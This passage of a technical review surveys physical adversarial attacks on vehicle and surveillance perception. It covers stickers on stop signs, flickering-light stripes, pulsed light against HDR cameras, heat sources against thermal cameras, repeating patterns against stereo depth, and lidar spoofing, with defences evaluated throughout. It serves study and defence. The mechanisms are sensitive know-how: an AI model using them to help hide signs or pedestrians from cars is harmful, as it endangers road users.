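The researchers tested three published attacks, the sticker method RP2 (2018), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022), against four detectors, YOLO v2, v3 and v5 and Faster R-CNN, in five combinations. They printed each altered sign at full size, stood it at the roadside and filmed it with an iPhone from the driving lane, at distances from 45 metres down to 4. They then calculated how often the detector found the sign in each distance range, using at least 400 frames per range.

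The simulated car then drove towards a virtual stop sign. Where the real detector had missed the altered sign in 60% of frames, for example, the researchers deleted each detection with 60% probability. The remaining detections went through a standard tracker, a planner from Baidu Apollo (an open-source driving system), and the brake and steering controllers.

Over the whole approach, the detectors missed the altered signs in an average of 5.2% to 71.2% of frames, depending on the combination. At speeds where the car stopped reliably for an unaltered sign, it never crossed the stop line when the sign was altered. The tests included ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph, but for YOLO v2 the result covers only 25 mph.

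The detection rates at each distance help explain why:

| Distance | YOLO v2, unaltered sign | YOLO v2, RP2 | YOLO v5, unaltered sign | YOLO v5, FTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% | 100% | 91.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% | 100% | 99.7% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% | 98.7% | 88.2% |
| 25–30 m | 0% | 0% | 89.4% | 48.4% |
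| 30–35 m | 0% | 0% | 52.3% | 3.9% |
| 35–40 m | 0% | 0% | 25.3% | 0% |
| 40–45 m | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 71.2% figure is for RP2 on YOLO v2, which couldn't detect even the unaltered sign from more than 20 metres away. By the same calculation, the unaltered sign has a "success rate" of about 66%, so the stickers added only 5 percentage points. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLO v2 detected the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one. FTE had a larger effect on YOLO v5, but almost all of it came beyond 20 metres.

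### Tracking and braking distance

Apollo's tracker starts following an object after four detections in a row and drops it after six misses in a row. A few missed frames therefore make no difference to the planner.

To make the car overrun the line, the attacker has to keep the sign off the tracker's list until the car is too close to stop. A car travelling at speed v and slowing at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. Under hard braking at 6 metres per second squared, that is about 10 metres from 25 mph, 15 metres from 30 mph and 20 metres from 35 mph. If the sign is hidden only at longer range, the car still has time to stop once it detects the sign, and hiding the sign only within the stopping distance has no effect because the car is already braking.

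The SIB attack on YOLO v3 shows how hard this is. At 30 mph, the car had to register the sign by the time it was 15 metres away. Between 15 and 20 metres, YOLO v3 still detected the altered sign in 90.4% of frames. If misses are independent, the chance of missing it in six given consecutive frames is 0.096⁶, or less than one in a million.

The simulation, however, deleted detections at random, which assumes that each miss is independent of the others. Real misses probably come in runs, because the angle and light barely change from one frame to the next. If a detector misses half the frames at random, the chance that it misses any given six frames in a row is 1 in 64. If it misses the same number of frames in one unbroken stretch, the tracker will drop the sign. The simulation may therefore have underestimated how often an attack of moderate strength would work.

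The result also depended on how hard the car braked. Wang and colleagues repeated the test of FTE on YOLO v5 at 35 mph with gentler braking of 3.4 metres per second squared, which raises the stopping distance from about 20 metres to 36. The same attack then made the car run the sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system. With hard braking, it caused no violations. They don't give a rate for the unaltered sign under gentle braking, and YOLO v5 detected that sign only a quarter of the time at 35 to 40 metres, so some of these failures might have happened without an attack.

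### Attacks designed for the whole car

Wang and colleagues then changed two things about how the attacks were trained. The first was the mix of sign sizes. Like most attacks that allow for distance, the originals used simulated signs of many sizes, with every size equally likely. But as a car approaches a sign, its camera records more frames in which the sign is small. Suppose a sign is 25 pixels wide at 40 metres, 50 at 20 metres and 100 at 10 metres. At a steady speed, the car takes twice as long to cover the first 20 metres as the next 10, so the camera records twice as many frames of the sign between 25 and 50 pixels wide as between 50 and 100. In general, the number of frames at a given width is proportional to 1 divided by the width squared, so Wang and colleagues drew the simulated sizes in those proportions.

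The second was to concentrate the attack on the distances that can affect the outcome, from where the detector first detects an ordinary sign to where the car must start braking.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Violations, original attack | Violations, redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
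| FTE, YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

Together, the two changes raised violations by about 70 percentage points on average, much more than the first (20 points) or the second (28 points) did alone. The 10% figure also needed an extra penalty to make the pattern smoother.

Higher speeds helped the attacker, because a faster car has to detect the sign from further away, where it is smaller and easier to hide. At 25 mph, the attack on YOLO v5 had to hide the sign from a car 10 to 15 metres away. At that distance, the redesigned version without the smoothness penalty hid it in only 4% of frames.

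The average success rate was a poor guide to how often the vehicle would commit a violation. With the first change alone, RP2's average rose only from 71.2% to 74.2%, but violations at 25 mph rose from 0% to 90%. In the stretch of road that mattered, the detector's misses rose from 33.1% to 54.7%.

Some older attacks do change what the whole car does. Wang and colleagues tested a 2020 T-shirt pattern designed to hide pedestrians, adding it digitally to real video. The original pattern caused the simulated car to hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs on average. At 25 mph the rate was 0% to 20%, depending on the detector, and at 35 mph it was 60% to 100%. The redesigned pattern raised the average to 82%.

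All of these attacks were white-box, and the simulated car relied on its camera to find the sign or pedestrian. Wang and colleagues point out that a car could check the camera against lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. This would make a pedestrian harder to hide, but they don't consider it a complete defence.

### Four commercial cars

Some of the same researchers later tested cars that people can buy. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, borrowed or rented four models from the 2023 and 2024 model years and drove them past altered signs on the roof of a parking structure. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they call the cars C1 to C4 and don't reveal which is which.

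The cars' software is secret, so the attacks had to transfer from other models. The researchers computed stickers with RP2, SIB and FTE, each against YOLO v5 and against Faster R-CNN, and put them on stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. They drove past each sign three times at 5 mph, the speed limit on the roof. They counted an attack as successful if the dashboard didn't show the sign when it should have. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

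| Car | Sign | Remembers signs it has seen | Attacks tried | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | No | 6 | 0 |
| C2 | Stop | Yes | 6 | 2 |
| C2 | Speed limit | Yes | 6 | 0 |
| C3 | Speed limit | Yes | 6 | 0 |
| C4 | Speed limit | Yes | 6 | 0 |

Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed in all three runs and two succeeded in all three, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The papers that introduced the three attacks reported transfer rates averaging 51.6%. Those rates came mostly from counting frames on openly available detectors, so part of the gap reflects differences in the targets and in how success was measured.

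Published transfer rates did not predict which attacks would work. FTE had the highest rate, 89.8%, and had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its original paper, but it failed against all four cars here. RP2 had the lowest, 18.9%, and was one of the two attacks that worked. The researchers had to rebuild the attacks because none of the code was public, which could explain some of the failures. But their versions did about as well as the originals, or better, in repeats of the original tests.

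Three runs per combination also give only a rough estimate of an attack's success rate. An attack that works 60% of the time would still fail all three runs about 6% of the time. The researchers argue that more runs would probably have given the same results, since nothing varied between the three. They also say that 30 runs per sign would have taken at least ten hours per car, during which the light would have changed.

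They estimate that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That seems generous, because they counted every car sold by five brands, including one they didn't test, and assumed that each brand uses the same system in all its models.

### Cars that remember signs

While investigating the low success rate, Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars keep detected signs in memory. They parked each car, put a sign in front of it for one or three seconds, and took the sign away. Up to a minute later, they drove the car past the place where the sign had been. C2, C3 and C4 behaved every time as though the sign were still there, but C1 never did.

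These cars store the sign and its location until they have driven past it, whereas ordinary tracking typically keeps an object for three seconds at most. This suits speed limits, which apply from the sign onwards. The three cars that recognise speed limits show a new one only when they are about halfway past the sign.

A car with this kind of memory needs to detect the sign only once, so an attacker who wants to hide it has to succeed every time. An attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there needs to succeed only once. If the car has n independent chances to detect a sign, and the attack works with probability p each time, then:

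chance of hiding a real sign = pⁿ

chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a car remembers any sign it detects and has ten independent chances to detect one. An attack that hides a real sign 90% of the time must succeed all ten times to fool the car, which happens 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the time. An attack that fakes a sign 10% of the time needs to succeed only once, which happens 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, of the time. The hiding attack is therefore weaker against this car, even though its success rate on a single frame is nine times as high.

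Wang and colleagues used this to score attacks without a commercial car. They measured each attack's success over separate 5-metre stretches of road, then multiplied the results together. The number of chances depended on the car's speed and how quickly it memorises a sign, so they averaged over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and memorising times of 0.05 to 1 second. The transfer figures below are averages over six detectors the attacker could not access.

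| Hiding attack | White-box, average per frame | White-box, with memory | Transfer, average per frame | Transfer, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

A hiding attack can fail if it is weak over just one stretch of the car's approach. RP2 hid the sign almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres, where a car with memory can detect the sign and remember it. SIB has one version that hides signs and another that fakes them. In the white-box test, the hiding version was about three times as successful as the faking version per frame, but with memory the faking version scored 87.6%, against 45.1% for hiding.

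This score suits a dashboard display better than an automatic brake. If the car first detects the stop sign from 5 metres away, the dashboard will show it and the attack will count as a failure. But at 30 mph the car needs about 15 metres to stop, so it would pass the sign before stopping.

The calculation also treats the chances as independent, the assumption that most hurts hiding attacks and most helps faking attacks. If the detector made the same mistake at every chance, a 90% hiding attack would work 90% of the time and a 10% faking attack 10% of the time, with or without memory. Real cars presumably fall between these two cases.

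Driving at 5 mph may have made the cars look safer than they would be in traffic. Suppose a car can detect a sign from 40 metres away and needs one second to memorise it. At 5 mph, the car gets about 18 chances to memorise the sign, so an attack that blocks each chance with 90% probability blocks all of them only 15% of the time. At 30 mph, the car gets about three chances, and the same attack works 73% of the time. Nobody knows whether any of the 28 failed combinations would have worked at normal speed.

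### What memory doesn't explain

Memory is probably not the main defence, because C1, the only car without this kind of memory, resisted all six attacks. C2, the only car that any attack fooled, has it.

The two successes on C2 are hard to explain if the detector's chances to spot a sign were independent. To hide a sign at 18 chances in each of three runs, an attack has to work 54 times in a row. Even an attack that works 98% of the time would do this only about a third of the time. Either C2's detector had almost no ability to detect those two signs, or its mistakes were strongly linked from one moment to the next.

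A simpler explanation for many of the failures is that the stickers never fooled the cars' detectors. Wang and colleagues say memory could be one major factor, but they can't separate its effect from poor transfer because they saw only what the dashboard displayed. They speculate that C2's stop-sign detector is tuned to avoid false alarms or is an older design. They reported the weakness to the manufacturer.

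The researchers didn't try to fool the cars with fake signs, which is the easier attack by their own calculations. They also didn't test whether an altered sign would make any car brake or fail to brake.

### An earlier test at road speed

An older experiment fooled a commercial car much more often, and at more realistic speeds. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues altered speed-limit signs to look like different speed limits and drove past them at 30 to 70 km/h on a test track in Israel. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs worked on almost every lap.

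The 40% success rate applies only to signs that had passed a demanding selection, not to typical altered signs. The researchers started with about 1,500 designs, showed them on a television screen, and photographed them from various distances and angles. They kept about 100 that fooled a second classifier in more than 90% of the views, then chose by hand which to print. The result is still fair, because a real attacker could select signs the same way.

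Morgulis and colleagues also defined success differently. They counted an ignored sign as a failed attack, whereas for Wang and colleagues it was the only kind of success. Some signs unexpectedly froze the car's sign recognition for about a minute, which Morgulis and colleagues counted as a success. Their 40% therefore can't be compared directly with the 6.67% from the parking structure.

Memory may matter less for attacks that make a car misread a sign. When a car reads a 50 km/h sign as 100 in some frames and correctly in others, the outcome depends on which reading it keeps. If it keeps the first, the attacker needs to fool it only from far away. If later readings replace earlier ones, the attacker needs to fool it only in the last stretch before the sign. Wang and colleagues raised this question but left it for future work.

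### Steering a small robot car

A car can take several seconds to decide whether to stop at a stop sign, but it has to correct its steering continuously and may act on each frame as it arrives. In their March 2026 tests, Nguyen and colleagues used small robot cars that steer towards a point their network picks on the road ahead, with no tracker or memory in between.

Each run lasted 13 seconds, with five seconds of normal driving followed by eight under attack, at 1 to 2 metres per second. The researchers repeated each attack ten times. They inserted the fast-method and PGD perturbations in software, after the camera, but they also tested one physical attack, in which a projector threw false lane lines onto the track. Steering deviation here is the average difference from the normal steering command:

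| Attack | Steering deviation | Change in processing time | Change in frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | – | – |
| Random noise | 0.196 | +8% | −1% |
| Fast method | 0.272 | +24% | −21% |
| PGD | 0.419 | +3,360% | −69% |
| Projected lane lines | 0.274 | −7% | +4% |
| Steering command overwritten | 0.723 | +2% | 0% |

PGD disturbed the steering more than the fast method did, but this may have been due to delay rather than a better perturbation. PGD took so long to compute that the car spent much of its time steering by old frames. The attack also started at a random point within the perturbation limit, which was 1 in the network's rescaled units, or about 57 levels. Its ten steps of 0.01 could then move each value by at most 6 levels, so most of the perturbation was random noise.

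The projected lines disturbed the steering about as much as the fast method did, and they required no access to the software. They worked by showing the network something it was supposed to follow, so we can't infer from them whether a faint perturbation could still work after being captured by the camera. Nguyen and colleagues didn't record whether the cars left their lane or hit anything, and they warn that steering deviation is only a stand-in for such outcomes. A larger vehicle with several sensors might respond quite differently.

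### Surveillance systems

A surveillance system builds up a track for each person over time. In their April 2026 review, Dela Cruz and colleagues argue that corrupting this track can matter more than hiding someone for one frame. For example, if the tracker swaps two people's identities, it may go on attaching one person's movements to the other.

An attacker who wants to disappear has to fool the system continuously, while one who wants to corrupt its records may need only a brief error at the right moment. Hiding a sign differs from faking one in a similar way. The review also covers attacks that create false detections, which could overwhelm a human operator with alerts.

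Many systems add thermal cameras at night, and a pattern that works in visible light may not change the heat a body gives off. Some attackers have designed patches that work on both kinds of camera. Others have made clothing with heating elements, which looks ordinary until the wearer switches them on. A test done with the heating off would miss the attack.

Dela Cruz and colleagues sort the evidence into five stages:

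1. Digital tests on one model, scored frame by frame.
2. Laboratory tests with a printed or wearable pattern at short range.
3. Tests with different distances, cameras and image processing.
4. Tests of whether the attack lasts through tracking and identification.
5. Tests with visible and thermal cameras together, including attacks that the wearer can switch on.

Most papers cover only the early stages, and far fewer cover all five. Defences are similarly narrow, and one that works against a particular pattern or camera often fails with another. The review suggests using the system's redundancy to spot attacks, for example by checking for sudden identity changes or for people who show up on the thermal camera but not the ordinary one.

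### Patterns against number-plate cameras in 2026

In August 2026 a project called noRecognition drew wide press coverage for patterns meant to confuse surveillance software. Fast Company Middle East reported that noRecognition's founder, the security professional Bill Swearingen, had run 31.7 million digital tests against 11 computer vision models and was offering the patterns on crowdfunded clothing. Begeek's *Le camouflage qui brouille les caméras de surveillance* (2026) adds that the models were open source and the project was still experimental. In the review's terms, these tests belong to the first stage, although they covered more models than usual.

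The first public field test, at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas, was much smaller. Swearingen and the car channel Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of the patterns and drove it past a Flock camera, which reads number plates. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen told TechCrunch, as TechSpot reported. Paganini (2026) was more cautious in *Project noRecognition*, describing the results as promising but with significant gaps between simulation and real-world use.

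A demonstration with one car and one camera can show that the software failed, but not that the pattern caused the failure. Testing that would require driving the same car past the same camera many times, with and without the wrap, because these cameras also make mistakes on ordinary cars. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* reports that Roseville, California, found that its Flock cameras read plates correctly only 29% of the time. At that rate, the cameras would fail to read an ordinary car's plate correctly on three passes in a row about 36% of the time. Roseville's figure may not apply to the camera at Def Con, and misreading a plate is not the same as failing to detect a car.

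In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Bruce Schneier worries that such clothing is mostly "security theater" and sees no reason to trust it without serious testing. Even a pattern that passed such tests would affect only the software. The camera would still record the car or the wearer, and anyone watching the footage could see them.

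## Can an attacker act on the sensor itself?

The lens, sensor and image processor weaken many perturbations that an attacker computes pixel by pixel. But each works properly only under certain conditions, such as steady light during an exposure, and an attacker can disrupt those conditions from outside the camera. Digital tests miss these weaknesses because the model receives a finished image.

| Stage | Condition for it to work properly | What the attacker does |
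|---|---|---|
| Optics | Nothing is stuck to the lens | Puts translucent dots on it |
| Exposure and readout | The light is steady while the sensor reads its rows | Lights a sign with a rapidly flickering lamp |
| Combining exposures | The light is steady from one exposure to the next | Aims pulses of light at the camera |
| Thermal processing | Nothing in view is far hotter than the rest | Puts a heat source in view |
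| Depth calculation | Each part of an object looks different from its neighbours | Shows a repeating pattern |
| Active ranging | The returning laser light is the device's own | Fires another laser at the device |

### Dots on the lens

Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, printed small coloured dots on transparent film and placed the film over a camera's lens. The dots are too close to the lens to be in focus, so each shows up as a large, faint blur. Below a certain size, shrinking a dot makes its blur fainter but no narrower, so the attacker can't create fine detail. The same blurs also appear in every picture.

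Each blur mixes the dot's colour into the scene:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × dot's value

Here α is the strength of the blur at that pixel. If α is 0.3 and the dot's value is 50, a pixel value of 200 drops to 155, while a value of 60 drops only to 57. The same sticker therefore produces a different perturbation depending on the scene.

Li and colleagues measured the blurs that real dots produced, then used a program to place six dots one at a time. For each dot, the program tried ten colours at 2,025 positions, and it fine-tuned the positions using gradients. The researchers filmed a keyboard, a street sign and a coffee mug through stickers designed for those objects, making five videos of 1,000 frames each. A ResNet-50 classifier gave the attacker's chosen label in 52.5% of frames and the correct label in 26.7%.

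For two of the stickers, the chosen label appeared more often on video (54.8% and 60.5%) than in digital tests (36% and 34%), but the digital tests covered many keyboards and signs, while each video showed only one. Another of the five targets was "space bar", which is a weak test because keyboards have space bars. The researchers did not test a vehicle or propose a defence.

### Stripes from a flickering lamp

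Most car cameras read their sensors row by row, so a lamp that changes colour during the readout leaves coloured stripes across the picture. If the lamp flickers fast enough, people see only steady light. *They See Me Rollin'* (2021) describes an early version of this attack that points a laser or other bright light at the camera. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, lit the sign instead, so they didn't have to aim at the camera lens on a moving car.

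The attack used PGD to design stripes that would change the sign's label. The stripes also had to stay in place on the sign, because otherwise they would roll through the picture and the label would keep changing. One version of the attack tracked the car from the roadside and adjusted the lamp to match. Another also used a device clamped to the camera's power wire to detect when each frame began.

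The researchers drove a car past a stop sign at about 10 km/h in daylight. They used a camera from Baidu Apollo's reference design and a sign classifier they had trained themselves.

| Attack | Frames misread | Frames with the main wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Random stripes | almost none | almost none |
| Designed stripes, no timing control | 54.5% | 22.4% |
| Timed from the roadside | 81.5% | about 50% |
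| Timed with a device on the car | at least 89.5% in every run | 83.2% |

In the last row, the main wrong label is "priority road", the one the attacker chose. The paper's headline figures of 94% and 97% come from the best runs. Random stripes almost never worked, so the attack depended on the optimised pattern.

Speeds of 10 to 30 km/h made no noticeable difference. The detector still found the sign despite the stripes, and Guo and colleagues did not test what a car would do with the wrong label. They suggest sensors that expose all rows at once or in random order, training on attacked images, and checking signs against a second camera or a map, but they did not test any of these defences.

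### Pulses between exposures

A high-dynamic-range (HDR) camera often takes several exposures in quick succession, short ones for bright areas and long ones for dark areas, and merges them. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, aimed pulses of light at such cameras so that some exposures received more of the light than others. The camera then merges mismatched exposures, and the resulting image may be too dark, too bright or low in contrast, depending on the camera.

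Tests on seven cameras in dim light compared pulsed light with steady light of the same measured brightness and with irregular flashes. Compared with steady light, pulsed light reduced picture brightness by at least 80% in half of the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro and about a third of those from a Wyze security camera. Three other cameras mostly produced brighter pictures.

The percentages make the darkening sound worse than it was, because the room was already dark. On the Wyze camera, median brightness was 11.2 with no added light, 68.2 under steady light and 9.0 under the pulses. The pulses therefore made the picture only slightly darker than it was with no attack, even though a lamp was shining at the camera. Still, the camera switched on its spotlight or infrared lamp, as if the scene were too dark, in all ten trials with pulses and in none of the twenty with other lighting.

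Merging exposures can't explain all of the brightness loss, because 27% to 30% of frames from a camera that wasn't using HDR also lost at least half their brightness.

The eighth device was a comma 3X, which runs the driver-assistance software openpilot. Domeke and colleagues tested it in a parked car with the light 3 metres in front. In the image, a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23% of frames, but a speed-limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter. The display stopped showing either a planned path or a blocked one. The researchers couldn't see what the software had detected, and they never drove the car during an attack.

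The proposed defence compares the exposures before merging them and discards one that doesn't fit the others. In simulated night scenes, it found the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases and reduced the median brightness error from 60% to 13%. But the researchers corrupted only the longest exposure. The prototype also added about 0.11 seconds per picture, which is too slow for video at 30 frames per second.

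### Heat in front of a thermal camera

A thermal camera can record thousands of levels of heat, which its software usually reduces to 256. The simplest way is to make the coldest point 0 and the hottest 255:

output = 255 × (value − coldest) ÷ (hottest − coldest)

Suppose the values in a scene range from 100 to 200 and a pedestrian measures 150, which gives an output of about 128. If an object measuring 1,100 enters the view, the pedestrian's output falls to about 13, close to the background.

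Most automotive cameras use a method that spreads the levels more usefully than the simple formula does. But Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *The Heat is On* that one common method behaves like the simple formula when a scene contains many different temperatures. At one typical setting, this would happen in 19% to 61% of the images in three public collections.

The researchers mounted three thermal cameras on a car and drove at 40 km/h towards a pedestrian standing beside a heat source. With two of the cameras, the three detectors tested missed the pedestrian 93% to 100% of the time. With the third camera, which uses a proprietary method, the detectors missed the pedestrian 43% to 78% of the time. In at least some of the tests, the researchers had set one camera to follow the simple formula, which favoured the attack.

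Thermal cameras also recalibrate every few minutes to correct for drift. A heat source in view during recalibration can leave a false shape in the picture that remains after the source has gone, until the next recalibration. In the 40 km/h tests, detectors mistook such shapes for pedestrians at least 92%, 84% and 55% of the time, depending on the camera. A third attack used reflections inside the lens, but the researchers tested it in motion only at 2.5 km/h and within a few metres.

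Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose a software change for each weakness:

- ignore sharp spikes of heat when setting the contrast
- pause the correction for any pixel whose correction keeps rising
- suppress the spot where a very hot object's reflection would appear.

With the contrast fix, a detector again found a standing pedestrian in 96% to 100% of images. The fixes were tested against the original attacks, so an attacker who designed a new attack to get around the fixes might do better.

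### Repeating patterns and depth

A stereo camera estimates distance by matching points between its left and right images. Nearby points shift more between the two images than distant ones. Suppose the distance in metres is 100 divided by the shift in pixels, so an object 10 metres away shifts by 10 pixels. If its surface has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, shifts of 6 and 14 pixels match just as well. Those shifts correspond to distances of 16.7 and 7.1 metres.

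Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, used simple repeating patterns to control the distance a stereo camera measured. On the ZED2, a commercial model, they made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. They found similar weaknesses in a second commercial camera, two standard matching algorithms and three neural networks.

University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes an attack in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, making part of the vehicle seem closer. In a driving test, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular self-driving framework. In the driving simulator CARLA, the attack worked at up to 40 km/h.

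Simple repetition doesn't fool every network. *DepthVanish* (2025) gives an example in which a network estimated that a patch with a plain repeating pattern was 7.1 metres away, when the true distance was 7 metres. The result presumably depends on the details of the pattern and the network.

Other attackers optimise their patterns against a particular stereo model. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a camouflage texture that blends an object into the background in the depth estimate. But *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) reports that optimised patches transfer poorly between stereo models with different designs. A simple repeating pattern may transfer better because it exploits an ambiguity in stereo matching itself.

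Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that existing defences against such attacks were ineffective. Their own defence uses the similarity scores from the matching to detect when several distances fit and suppress the wrong ones. For neural networks, they changed the model so that it would respond differently to repeating patterns.

### False lidar echoes

Lidar works out distance from the time each laser pulse takes to return:

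distance = speed of light × time ÷ 2

A lidar measures distance by timing the echoes of its laser pulses, so an echo that returns after 200 billionths of a second comes from an object 30 metres away. A basic lidar can't tell its own echo from the light of another laser. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes how early attackers exploited this confusion to add false points to the lidar's 3D picture. An attacker can also remove an object from the picture by flooding the receiver with pulses that hide the real echoes.

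Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable pattern, called a fingerprint. The survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) explains that these features make it harder to inject a chosen shape. Flooding is harder to prevent because the attacker doesn't have to synchronise with the lidar. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) cites earlier research showing that none of the existing protections reliably prevents serious failures, such as missing a pedestrian.

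Earlier tests on moving vehicles were limited to about 5 km/h. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, a 2025 security conference paper by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, describes a system that tracks a vehicle's lidar and aims the laser automatically. They used it on a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h. Their version of flooding also worked on lidars with fingerprinting, though it required some knowledge of when the lidar scans each direction. They also tested a removal attack on a vehicle running the driving software Autoware, but for safety they did this at 5 km/h, at night and on a private road.

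*A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) presents a lidar chip meant to use only the echoes of its own pulses. It randomizes its settings for every shot, so even an attacker who knows how the defence works can't predict the next pulse. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* instead proposes rebuilding the scene from the complete light signal while the jamming continues.

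### Which attacks need gradients?

The stickers and stripes are closest to ordinary adversarial examples, since their designers optimised them against a classifier. But even the stripes can work without gradients. Using only the classifier's outputs, Guo and colleagues got the stop sign misread in 73.4% of frames with the roadside version. In a stationary test on a yield sign, however, that version's success rate was 0% without gradients and 54.8% with them.

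The pulsed light, the heat, the plain repeating patterns and the basic lidar attacks need no gradients, because they exploit how the sensor works. A gradient-based robustness score therefore does not measure whether they will succeed. Even if a car's detector could withstand every perturbation up to ε = 8, a repeating pattern could still make the car misjudge the distance to an obstacle that the detector had recognised correctly. Heat can also change the pixels by far more than ε, as with the pedestrian whose output fell from 128 to 13.

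Testers can study such effects digitally if they first measure what the sensor does. Bhupathiraju and colleagues added the false shapes from their thermal cameras to a public set of driving images, and the detectors mistook up to 93.9% of the shapes for pedestrians. But this approach only works for weaknesses the tester already knows about.

### Aim, range, timing and visibility

An attacker needs physical access to the camera to put a sticker on it. The more precise version of the stripe attack also requires access to the car, perhaps through a dishonest mechanic. The roadside version requires no access to the car, but it can follow only one vehicle at a time, and the attacker has to know the camera's specifications.

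Light-based attacks weaken with distance and in bright surroundings. On the iPhone, the pulses changed median brightness by 61 levels from 2 metres away but by 13 from 8 metres. In simulation, they darkened a night scene by 55% and changed a daytime one by about 2%. The stripes worked in ordinary daylight, but the researchers expect direct sunlight on the sign to overwhelm them. The stripes also became less effective beyond about 25 metres, although a car may give more weight to later readings, taken closer to the sign.

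Timing matters most for the stripe attacks. Pulsed light does not have to match the HDR camera's exposures exactly, and the thermal calibration attack tolerates errors of several seconds. Lidar attacks on moving vehicles depend more on aim, so Sato's group built an automatic tracker.

People may not notice any of these attacks. The sticker's blurs look like dust, the flickering lamp looks like ordinary lighting, and heat and infrared lasers are invisible. A repeating pattern is visible, but it can look like an ordinary fence or striped wall. Sara Rampazzi, who led the stereo research, told the University of Florida that such errors can also happen naturally, which makes them "a safety problem." Sunlight or a hot exhaust can likewise disturb a thermal camera's calibration. Manufacturers therefore have reason to fix these weaknesses even if they consider an attack unlikely.

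### Does combining sensors help?

An attack on one sensor may leave another unaffected, so a car can compare the two. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that sends false lidar returns to a vehicle that works out its position by matching lidar scans. The paper's defence compares the scan-matching result with data from motion sensors, which the laser can't affect. This defence detected the attacks accurately and reduced the resulting position errors.

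Merging sensors inside a neural network is less dependable. Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested two networks that combine thermal and visible images, and altered only the thermal ones. Average precision for pedestrians, which had been at least 0.94, fell by 0.80 in one network and 0.31 in the other. False shapes from calibration fooled the networks at most 56% and 70% of the time, less often than they fooled detectors using thermal images alone. But false shapes from lens reflections fooled them up to 91% and 98% of the time, perhaps because the networks gave the bright thermal signal too much weight. The stereo attack also affected a model that combines stereo images with lidar.

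An attacker can also make false lidar data agree with a camera. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Cyber attacks can fool lidar on autonomous vehicles* describes research in which systems combining a camera with lidar usually recognised false lidar points that clashed with the camera image, but accepted carefully placed ones. A single camera records an object's direction but not its distance, so a false point in the right direction can match the image even at the wrong distance. Cosmos' *Warning* reports that the researchers suggested adding 3D cameras or sharing data between nearby cars. 3D cameras would help only if the attacker couldn't fool them too.

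How the car resolves disagreements between sensors also matters. If it brakes whenever either sensor detects an obstacle, an attacker has to fool both sensors to hide a pedestrian but only one sensor to fake a pedestrian. If it brakes only when both detect an obstacle, hiding a pedestrian becomes easier and faking one becomes harder.

Some tasks may have no backup sensor. Domeke and colleagues point out that radar and lidar may still detect a pedestrian when the camera fails, but may not be able to read a sign or recognize a red traffic light.

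## Do the same limits apply to sound played through the air?

An attacker can alter a recording so that speech-recognition software transcribes words that nobody said. They can give the software the altered file directly or play it from a loudspeaker near someone else's phone.

### From the loudspeaker to the model

A digital recording is a list of numbers, called samples, that represent air pressure over time. Speech software commonly uses 16,000 samples per second, each a whole number from −32,768 to 32,767. When someone plays the recording, the loudspeaker reproduces some frequencies better than others. The sound reaches the microphone both directly and after bouncing off walls and furniture, mixed with background noise. The microphone adds more noise, and a circuit turns the signal back into samples. The device may then compress the audio, which discards detail that people can't hear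 and perhaps part of the perturbation too.

Echoes differ from room to room, but engineers can measure them by playing a short click and recording what the microphone picks up. This recording, the click followed by its fading echoes, is the room's impulse response, h. Every sample of a sound x acts like a small click with the same set of echoes, so adding them all up simulates playback in that room:

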